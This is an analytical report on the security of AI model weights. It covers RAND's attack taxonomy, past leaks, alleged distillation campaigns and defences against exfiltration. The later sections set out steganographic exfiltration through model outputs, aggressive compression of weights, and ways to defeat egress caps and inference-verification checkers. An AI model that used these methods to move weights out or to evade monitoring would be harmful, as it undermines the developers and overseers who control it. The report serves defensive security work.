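| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to machines; planting devices; access to devices kept elsewhere; getting past guards and locks; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | A thief copies the weights from a laptop in a hotel room |
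| Supply-chain attacks | Products and services the company uses; outside code it builds into its own; suppliers with access to its information | Intruders break into a cloud provider and reach its customers' machines |
| Human intelligence | Bribery and cooperation; extortion; getting an agent hired; pressure on the organisation; access the organisation has approved | A foreign agency pays an engineer for a copy |

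Most thefts would combine several of these methods. An intruder might trick an engineer out of a password, use it to gain wider access and then find a poorly guarded copy of the weights. They would still have to move the file out of the network, and the time this takes affects their chances of being caught.

RAND included most of the methods because it found evidence of real attacks that used them, usually on other kinds of computer system. It included several AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented thought such attacks were likely. Several experts said that states had used a few advanced methods, but could not point to public evidence. The list is a good guide to what a developer has to defend against, but it doesn't show that attackers have used every method to steal weights. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote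 control of a device.

### How RAND judged the attackers

RAND sorted attackers into five levels. The lowest is a capable amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and the next is a professional working alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. The third level covers insiders and criminal groups of about ten people with up to $1 million. The fourth is an ordinary operation by a leading cyber agency, with about 100 people and $10 million. The highest is a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

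RAND then scored each method from 1 to 5 at every level, 190 scores in all, for how likely a single operation was to succeed. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six national security officials. The experts gave estimates and suggested changes to the provisional scores, which they could also debate in workshops. The final scores are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, not calculated averages, and RAND set the experts' opinions aside where known attacks contradicted them. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

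The scores are for an average technology company with basic security, not a well-guarded AI laboratory. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several steps remain. If a theft took three steps and each had an even chance of success, it would work one time in eight. But each score describes a single attempt, and a valuable model may attract many, so at least one is more likely to succeed.

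The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about what states can do, especially by reading leaked signals or using many unknown flaws. On the AI-specific methods, most agreed only that nobody could be sure. RAND concluded that eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond attackers at the three lower levels but feasible for those at one or both of the higher levels. This would help a developer that isn't worried about states decide which defences it can leave out, but it rests partly on the opinions that varied most.

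The experts also agreed that insiders are a significant risk, although RAND lists only two of the 32 as specialists in insider threats. Insiders share a level with criminal groups, and each score describes the most capable attacker at that level, so a high score could reflect either an employee's access or a gang's hacking skill.

### Three leaks

The best-known leaks were much simpler than most of the methods on RAND's list. NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures, launched an image generator in October 2022. Within days an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the generator's weights and the company's source code began to circulate on file-sharing networks. NovelAI acknowledged the break-in, but the intruder's identity never became public. The model was small enough to run on a home computer with a gaming graphics card, and hobbyists soon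 blended it with other models. NovelAI later released better models, but it couldn't recall the leaked one.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The leak probably began with a person Meta had approved, but nobody has publicly identified that person. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to give researchers access. Within two weeks, programmers had a version of LLaMA running on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of the release. In July the company let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, which made the leaked weights much less valuable.

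The third leak came from a customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It did so well in users' tests that many suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this, saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. The leaked copy had rounded weights and contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy's source. Mensch didn't demand the model's removal and suggested only that the uploader credit Mistral. Hobbyists later modified the model.

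RAND counts two leaks of model weights, LLaMA's and Mistral's. Neither is known to have involved a break-in. Meta and Mistral had given the weights to other people and trusted them to keep their promises, so better protection of the developers' own servers would not have prevented the leaks.

### Why so few thefts have come to light

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the US lead in AI by stealing an advanced model. The Reuters journalist Alper, who reported the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, added that few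 cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known.

The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and no detailed public reply had come to light by mid-November. Senators Grassley and Banks had asked similar questions in April. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they wrote to nine companies and asked, among other things, how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. Senator Banks's office (2026) says the senators also asked whether the companies could prevent theft of their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of threats.

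Few thefts of model weights are known, which could mean that the weights are reasonably safe. The files are large, few people need a complete copy, and criminals have easier ways to make money. If a gang had stolen a leading model, it would probably have demanded a ransom or tried to sell the files, and somebody would eventually have talked. The absence of any such report is fairly good evidence that no criminal group has a leading company's best model.

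The three leaks are much weaker evidence about theft by states. They became known because somebody published the files, and an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its copy secret. RAND reports that advanced intruders usually remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

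Companies also keep quiet about break-ins. In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data were involved and it believed the hacker had no connection with a foreign government. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models, but OpenAI kept a serious intrusion out of the news for more than a year.

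A possible new case is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and blamed a well-known criminal group. In the second, intruders attacked a cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they accessed datasets and other AI-related data.

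*Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that those data included model weights. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed weights among the compromised data in its notice of 9 November. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, mentions "partially created" models, but in connection with the first break-in. None of these accounts identifies the models. Fireworks mostly runs open-weight models, so the intruders may have taken customers' modified versions, or weights that anyone could already download. This was probably a theft of weights, but nothing suggests that they included those of a leading company's closed model.

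The Fireworks case also shows how theft can lead to sabotage. Inc. Russia reports that the intruders obtained an access key that Fireworks had received from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. They then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Cursor says it detected and blocked the last of their activity on 1 November.

### Copying abilities through distillation

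Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and less than $100 training the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than LLaMA had, but its knowledge was still limited by its small size. Distillation copies only the capabilities that a model's answers reveal and the new model can learn, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief all of them.

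RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors because it studied the copying and imitation of models as well as theft. It separately lists model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out some of its actual weights. In 2024, a team that included Google DeepMind researchers used this method to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Nobody has publicly extracted all the weights of a large language model.

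On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $150,000, far less than training a leading model.

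According to the agencies, the companies evaded American developers' ban on customers in China by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing pools of premium subscriptions. They particularly wanted the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training another model than the answer alone. The agencies said Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2.

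Some of the agencies' details don't fit together. They said that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the public couldn't use GPT-5 until August 2025 or Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the distillation dates would still be too early. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems are reasons for caution about the claims on particular models, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

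The agencies also claimed distillation was the "core" of the companies' development, "not merely a supplement". This is harder to establish than the distillation itself. According to CBS News, Moonshot says Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If this is true, Moonshot must have added something of its own, since a model trained only to imitate another rarely overtakes it. The agencies called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments.

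A few weeks later, OpenAI made a more specific accusation against people linked to Moonshot. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI disrupted a campaign to obtain the hidden reasoning of its models, which had begun on 1 July. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got a model to write it out in readable form. OpenAI said the operators hadn't broken its encryption, entered a database or read users' stored conversations. It connected a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't say whether all the operators belonged to one group.

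In *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, Shepard (2026) reported that none of the six companies immediately responded to the agencies' accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some answers from those models.

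### Whether distillation is theft

American officials and companies often describe distillation as theft. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek "stole" its intellectual property, according to Fox News. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, in similar language. But Kratsios said that distilled models don't reproduce all the abilities of the originals. The joint advisory is more careful. The three agencies called distillation a legitimate technique in itself, but objected to its scale, its targets and the breach of American companies' terms of use.

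The best argument for calling distillation theft is that distillers use somebody else's expensive work to build a competing product, after agreeing not to, and often hide their identity. But they have usually paid for the answers, and the developer still has its model. American companies also distill other companies' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says that the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate some of its training data, and that American developers trained their own models on pirated books and copied web articles.

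Collecting a model's answers under false identities or in breach of contract can be wrong without making the answers stolen property. "Unauthorised distillation" is therefore a more accurate term than "theft", and using it keeps these cases out of counts of stolen weights. The distinction also matters for safety, because a stolen model keeps its refusals until the thief removes them, whereas a distilled model may never have learned to refuse, depending on which answers its developer collected.

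The alleged distillation is also weak evidence against weight theft. If the six companies had the weights of Claude or GPT, they would have had little need to buy answers through resellers. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have stolen weights and kept them from commercial companies, whose products might reveal the theft.

Distillation is harder to prevent than theft of the weights, because a developer has to sell its model's answers. The three agencies recommended looking for accounts that run day and night or reach their limits as soon as they are opened. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also advised altering the answers given to suspected distillers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This amounts to poisoning the distiller's training data, and a wrongly suspected customer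 would get worse answers without knowing why.

A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, recommended penalties for illicit extraction. Uren (2026) regards distillation as stealing, but had already doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. Even strict account checks would leave a gap because, as Tom's Hardware points out, a company can buy records of genuine customers' conversations with a model, and the developer has no reason to suspect those customers.

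## Detecting model weights as they leave

Anyone stealing a model's weights has to get a very large file out of the developer's network. In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting how much data can leave, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes as plain text, so 1 TB of weights is the size of more than 160 million such answers.

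A developer can use this difference to slow down a theft over the network. The time the thief needs is:

time = size ÷ (compression factor × hidden transfer rate)

The size is how much space the weights take up on the developer's server. The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief makes the weights before sending them. The hidden transfer rate is how much data the thief can send each day without anyone noticing.

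A thief who sends out 1 GB a day needs 1,000 days to steal a 1 TB model. By then the model will probably be out of date, and the developer will have had almost three years to discover the intruder. If the thief first compresses the model sixteenfold, to 62.5 GB, the theft takes 62.5 days.

### How far a thief can compress a model

When companies compress their own models, they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size because the result has to run efficiently. A thief can compress a model much further and repair it afterwards. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., January 2026) tested how much further the compression can go.

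Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a short table of typical groups. It then does the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. The thief later uses the table to rebuild approximate weights and trains the model a little more to restore its abilities.

The researchers reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, though the ratio is about fourteen. They repaired the compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the number used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the compressed weights must have kept most of the model's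 knowledge.

The damage was greater when measured by how well the model predicted web text. It typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost much more of its MMLU score, which fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight, possibly because it received only a twentieth as much repair training.

Brown and colleagues suggest that still larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 160 for Llama 3 70B. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because they didn't fully test the model's abilities. Developers should plan for 16-fold compression, but the evidence that a model can be compressed 100-fold and remain useful is weak.

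To estimate how long a theft would take, the researchers imagined a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which takes up 3.6 TB at 16 bits each. The thief already controls the server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't physically reach the machines. Because the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the thief uses steganography, hiding the data in the model's ordinary answers, for instance by choosing between two synonyms to signal a 0 or a 1. The thief collects the answers through fake accounts.

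The researchers assumed that the thief could use up to 200,000 accounts a day, out of 100 million users, and that up to a tenth of the data in each answer could be stolen material. The table applies these upper limits to four kinds of service and uses the study's compression factor of 32.

| What each account receives daily | Hidden transfer rate | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
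|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB a day | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB a day | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB a day | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB a day | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The times in the last column double if the weights are compressed sixteenfold instead of 32-fold. Sixteenfold may be the better assumption, because 32-fold compression leaves only half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model's MMLU score had already fallen to 48.4 per cent at 0.58 bits.

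The study assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, a thief would have about a 0.25 per cent chance of remaining undetected for 6,000 days and an 83 per cent chance of remaining undetected for 188. In practice, the daily chance would depend on the thief's behaviour. An attack through 200,000 accounts is easier to notice than one through 200, and the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's servers might also attract attention.

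### How egress limits work

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, a thief can't send out more than 10 GB, whatever the method. The cap works even if nobody detects the theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for defending against the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it still holds if other defences fail.

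The cap on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all transfers, because intruders routinely split up what they steal. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes a group called LuminousMoth that split files to get round a 5 MB limit. It also lists a malicious program that sends data 27 characters at a time.

Developers must set the cap high enough to let customers' answers through. In the study's example, 100 million users who each receive 10 pages of text account for 3 TB a day, almost as much as the model. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one participant accepts that a leading model's total output may well be similar in size to its weights, and calls this a core assumption of the method. So the method can work if the total output is about as large as the weights, but not if it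 is many times larger.

Suppose the developer sets the cap at 3 TB a day and the thief uses 1 per cent of it. Stealing the 3.6 TB model would take 120 days, or 7.5 days with sixteenfold compression. The developer can also compress outgoing text, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text is generally easier to compress than weights. If the developer compresses the text tenfold and lowers the cap to match, a thief still using 1 per cent of the cap would need 75 days to steal the compressed weights.

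Video makes this approach impractical, because thirty minutes a day for 100 million users comes to more than 100,000 TB. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires other controls where outputs aren't much smaller than the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest that the servers holding the language model should send only text to separate servers, which would add the speech and images. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter limit, with the most capable model sending only a few bits at a time to a weaker model that writes the full answer.

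An egress limit is most useful for a model that the developer hasn't released. If 1,000 researchers each need 1 MB of text a day from the model, a cap of 1 GB a day is enough. A thief who compressed a 3.6 TB model sixteenfold and used the whole cap would still need 225 days to steal it. But researchers also move checkpoints between data centres, and each exception to the cap gives an insider an opportunity.

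The developer also has to set a delay longer than the time security staff need to find an intruder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a ten-hour delay might be enough to discourage companies from spreading a training run over separate groups of chips, but would clearly not protect weights from theft.

### Checking answers against the model

A popular service needs a loose cap, so its developer also has reason to look for stolen data in the answers. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers or unnatural wording, but not data hidden in fluent text. In November 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed recalculating a sample of the answers. (Inference means running a finished model.)

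A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks a token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should get almost the same answer. If a thief changes words in the original answer to carry stolen data, it no longer matches the repeated one.

The developer records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate server takes a random sample of these records and works out which token the model should have picked at each position, given the recorded tokens before it. One harmless difference therefore doesn't make the rest of the answer look wrong. The server can check all the positions at once, which makes checking an answer several times more efficient than generating it.

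Some differences are harmless. As in training, processors can add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the results slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. The checker estimates how likely such a difference is to have produced the recorded token, and accepts the token if the likelihood is high enough. It flags tokens that fall short, and treats them as more serious if they weren't among the model's top few choices. In the experiments, only about 2 per cent of positions had more than one plausible token.

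Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the text's capacity to carry data, making the theft at least 200 times slower. If the service sends out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

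The 0.5 per cent is an upper limit, since it assumes that the thief makes perfect use of every token the checker would accept. But the 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can send any tokens, at about 16 bits each, and simple filters would catch much of that output. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could hide 5 bits per word in natural text, or a little under 4 bits per token. The checker would allow only 0.08 bits per token, so it would slow that thief by a factor closer to 50, which would still extend the 188-day theft to about 24 years.

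The paper's abstract puts the false alarm rate for this result below 1 per cent, while its introduction gives 0.01 per cent. The first rate would mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens in a 500-token answer, and the second would mean one wrongly flagged token in every 20 such answers. Either way, staff can't investigate every flag, so they have to look for accounts or machines with unusually many. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents statistical methods for evidence that builds up in this way, which let an analyst check it repeatedly without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

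The sample doesn't need to be large. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data, about 460 answers chosen at random give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and 12,460 give the same chance of including at least 100. If the developer checks 1 per cent of all answers, and each check costs a third as much as writing the answer, the computing bill for running the model rises by about 0.3 per cent. Storing the records and running a secure second system cost extra.

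The experiments used ordinary prompts, so they don't show how much a thief could gain from prompts chosen to produce many near-ties. They also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. This may give a thief more freedom, depending on how a company has set it up.

### Hiding the arrangement of weights in memory

When a developer rents processors in someone else's data centre, a person with access to the hardware might read the weights from a processor's memory, or from the connection that carries them there, without breaking into the developer's software. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, June 2026) describes a program that makes weights copied this way harder to use.

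Software for running models usually stores the weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB blocks across memory. The developer's software tracks where each block is, so the model runs normally. CloakLM also fills the connection with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks. In the first, the attacker copies the processor's memory and tries different arrangements of the copied blocks until the model gives a known correct answer. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. Those 64 MB make up 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

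In the second attack, the attacker listens to the connection while the model loads. The researchers didn't have the special hardware this requires, so they simulated it. Without CloakLM, they recovered a small two-category classifier perfectly. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

CloakLM didn't measurably slow down the models' answers. It added between 9 seconds (for a model with 8 billion parameters) and 36 seconds (for one with 30 billion) to loading time, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per processor. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that encrypts data on the connection, adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times, according to figures that Jain and colleagues cite. It leaves the weights readable in the processor's memory, so a developer could use it together with CloakLM.

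However, the weights in the scattered blocks are still unencrypted. The meaningless traffic only increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to about eight minutes, and the thief can then look for a faster way to reassemble the blocks than trying every arrangement. If the model is a modified version of an open-weight one, the thief could probably work out where each block belongs by comparing it with the public original. CloakLM's designers aim only to make theft harder. They also assume that the developer's own server is secure, so CloakLM wouldn't stop the intruder in the compression study.

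### Ways round the defences

These defences cover different routes, and none of them stops a thief who walks out with a disk.

| What the thief does | Egress limit | Checking answers | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides weights in answers | Slows the theft | Slows it further and may expose it | No protection |
| Uploads weights by another network route | Slows the theft if the cap covers that route | No protection | No protection |
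| Reads memory through shared hardware | Slows the theft only if the copy leaves through the capped network | No protection | Makes the copy hard to rebuild |
| Carries out a disk | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Corrupts the checking server | Still slows the theft | Fails | Doesn't depend on the checker |

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that thieves have to use the data centre's internet connection only if the centre's physical security is perfect. Otherwise, they could copy the weights to a portable drive, which takes about 17 minutes for 1 TB at 1 GB a second.

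An engineer could also use valid credentials to upload a checkpoint to outside storage. The checking server would not detect this, because it examines only the model's answers. An egress limit covering the whole data centre would slow the upload, unless the engineer had access to another copy elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then needs only the key from the main system. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the size of the weights no longer protects them.

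An intruder can defeat the check by taking control of the checking server and making it approve everything, by altering the records, or by predicting which answers the server will sample and hiding data in the others. The random seeds also need protection, because an intruder who can choose them can get the model to produce wording that carries stolen data. The checker will use the same seeds and find nothing wrong.

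Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend isolating the checking server, possibly under a separate team, and suggest that it could run a version of the software from before the break-in. The server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. But it only needs to send out its verdicts, so the developer can give it a very low egress limit.

An egress limit covers more routes than checking the model's answers does, and it needs little extra computing. Its main drawback is that staff can't move large files freely and the company may have to restrict images or video. A developer should start with an egress limit for unreleased models, and add checks on answers for public services whose traffic requires a high limit.

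Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Extra training made a model only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would extend a 62.5-day theft to 69 days at most. They also tested regularly transforming the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but a thief could mathematically undo much of the transformation.

Their watermark was more successful. Like the mark in Mistral's leaked model, it helps a developer trace a stolen copy, but to a particular server and time. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. The repair training in their compression experiment used about 800 times as many tokens as that, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

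## Employees who resist AI at work

Few people could steal a model's weights, but almost anyone with an office job can avoid an AI tool or try to make it look bad. In April 2026 Writer, a US company that sells AI agents to businesses, announced that 29 per cent of employees had admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, though much of what it counted isn't sabotage in the ordinary sense. The figure was 44 per cent among Generation Z, people born from about 1997 onwards.

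### The Writer survey

For the survey, Writer (2026) and the research firm Workplace Intelligence questioned 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives at companies with at least 100 staff between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. All the employees already used generative AI at work and, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), had non-technical jobs. The survey therefore missed employees who refuse to use AI at all. It also missed engineers, who have the best access to models and training data, so it can't show how common acts like those in the Beijing and ByteDance cases are.

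Neither Writer's press release nor its summary gives the wording of the question behind the 29 per cent. The press release says employees "admit to sabotaging" the strategy, while Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) says they are "actively sabotaging" it. A chart in Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025) gives a related question from the previous year's survey: "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to finish a report sooner could agree that they are working against the strategy, even if they mean no harm.

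A random sample of 1,200 people would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. For Generation Z, the margin would be about 6 points if they made up a fifth of the employees (240 people), as they did of the whole sample. On the same assumption, about 25 per cent of older employees also admitted to sabotage.

EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares the 44 per cent with 41 per cent in 2025. But Virtualization Review quotes Writer as giving the 41 per cent for millennials and Generation Z together, so the two figures may describe different groups. The share for all employees fell from 31 to 29 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

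Writer's publications also contradict each other on details. The press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries among the places surveyed, while the report's web page leaves them out and adds Australia. In the press release, 69 per cent of executives say their company is laying people off because of AI, but in the summary the same percentage are only planning to.

### What the employees had done

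The 2026 press release gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) adds tampering with performance reviews and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look less effective. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training and ignoring company guidelines. It refers to tampering with performance metrics rather than reviews, which matches Writer's 2025 wording. The percentages in the table come from the 2025 survey, as Virtualization Review reported them.

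| Kind of act | What Writer counted | Share of employees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusing to use AI tools or their output; refusing AI training | About 1 in 10 |
| Careless use | Entering company information into an unapproved tool | 27% |
| Rule-breaking | Using tools the employer doesn't permit | 20% |
| Rule-breaking | Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% |
| Rule-breaking | Ignoring guidelines on AI use (2026 survey) | Not given |
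| Deliberate damage | Tampering with metrics so that AI seems to underperform; deliberately producing poor work | About 1 in 10 |

Whether an act counts as sabotage depends on intent. An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot to sort it is careless, but one who does so to embarrass the company is causing deliberate damage. The most common acts in the table are things people do when they want to use AI but dislike the tools their employer provides. In 2025, 35 per cent of employees were paying for their own AI tools because their company didn't offer the ones they preferred.

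Writer uses the word "sabotage" loosely. Its press release gives entering proprietary information into public AI tools as the first example of sabotage, and 35 per cent of employees said in 2026 that they had done this. Only 29 per cent were counted as saboteurs, so at least 6 per cent of employees had done it without being counted.

The share who deliberately caused damage is less clear. Writer reported for 2025 that "1 out of 10 workers" had tampered with metrics, produced poor work on purpose, refused AI or refused training. If that means one in ten for all four acts together, fewer than 10 per cent may have done either of the first two, which are the damaging ones. If it means one in ten for each act, between 10 and 20 per cent did at least one of those two. The 2026 press release and summary give no figure for either damaging act.

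The survey indicates that roughly three in ten office workers who use AI at medium-sized and large companies say they have resisted their employer's plans or broken its rules, but it doesn't show that this many have damaged anything.

Thirty per cent of the self-described saboteurs said they feared losing their job to AI, which was the most common reason. Angelo reports that 28 per cent mentioned security risks, 26 per cent said AI reduced their value or creativity and 26 per cent blamed a poor company strategy. ITPro adds that 20 per cent complained of extra work. The figures total 130 per cent, so people could choose more than one reason. Saboteurs made up 29 per cent of employees, so about 9 per cent of all employees were saboteurs who feared for their jobs. The headline on Angelo's article attributes sabotage by Generation Z to this fear, but 70 per cent of the saboteurs didn't mention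 it, and the reasons he reports cover all ages.

Writer has a commercial interest in these results. An employee who uses an unapproved tool is often using a competitor's product, and Writer's summary ends by recommending a platform that IT departments can control and claiming that companies that buy Writer's own platform get an average return of 333 per cent. The numbers may still be accurate, but this interest helps explain why Writer put refusal, carelessness and damage under one alarming label, which 76 per cent of the executives surveyed called a serious threat to their company.

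### Whether other surveys agree

Gartner, a US business research firm, describes "AI sabotage" as a growing management risk. According to People Matters, Gartner's report cites Writer's 29 per cent figure, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. The report describes employees who approve AI projects in meetings and then work as before, who use personal tools instead of the company's, or who deliberately prompt a system to give bad answers. Only the last is clearly sabotage, and People Matters gives no figure for it.

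Gartner's figures mostly measure enthusiasm. The share of employees who used AI actively and viewed it positively fell from 23 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 per cent in its latest findings. Only 28 per cent of employees said they had enough information to understand AI and what it meant for their work.

Using personal AI tools for work is so common that it is a poor sign of hostility. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries and found that 88 per cent of employees with access to company AI also used personal AI tools for work, often to save time. Some of their employers may allow this. Employees who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools.

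Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) also reports a claim from TELUS Health, a Canadian company that provides health services to employers. Jamie MacLennan, who runs the company's Asia-Pacific business, told an audience in Sydney that its research had found "a significant number" of staff sabotaging AI strategies. The article gives no percentage. MacLennan's phrase "actively sabotaging their company's AI strategy" matches the wording on Writer's web page, so he may have been repeating Writer's finding.

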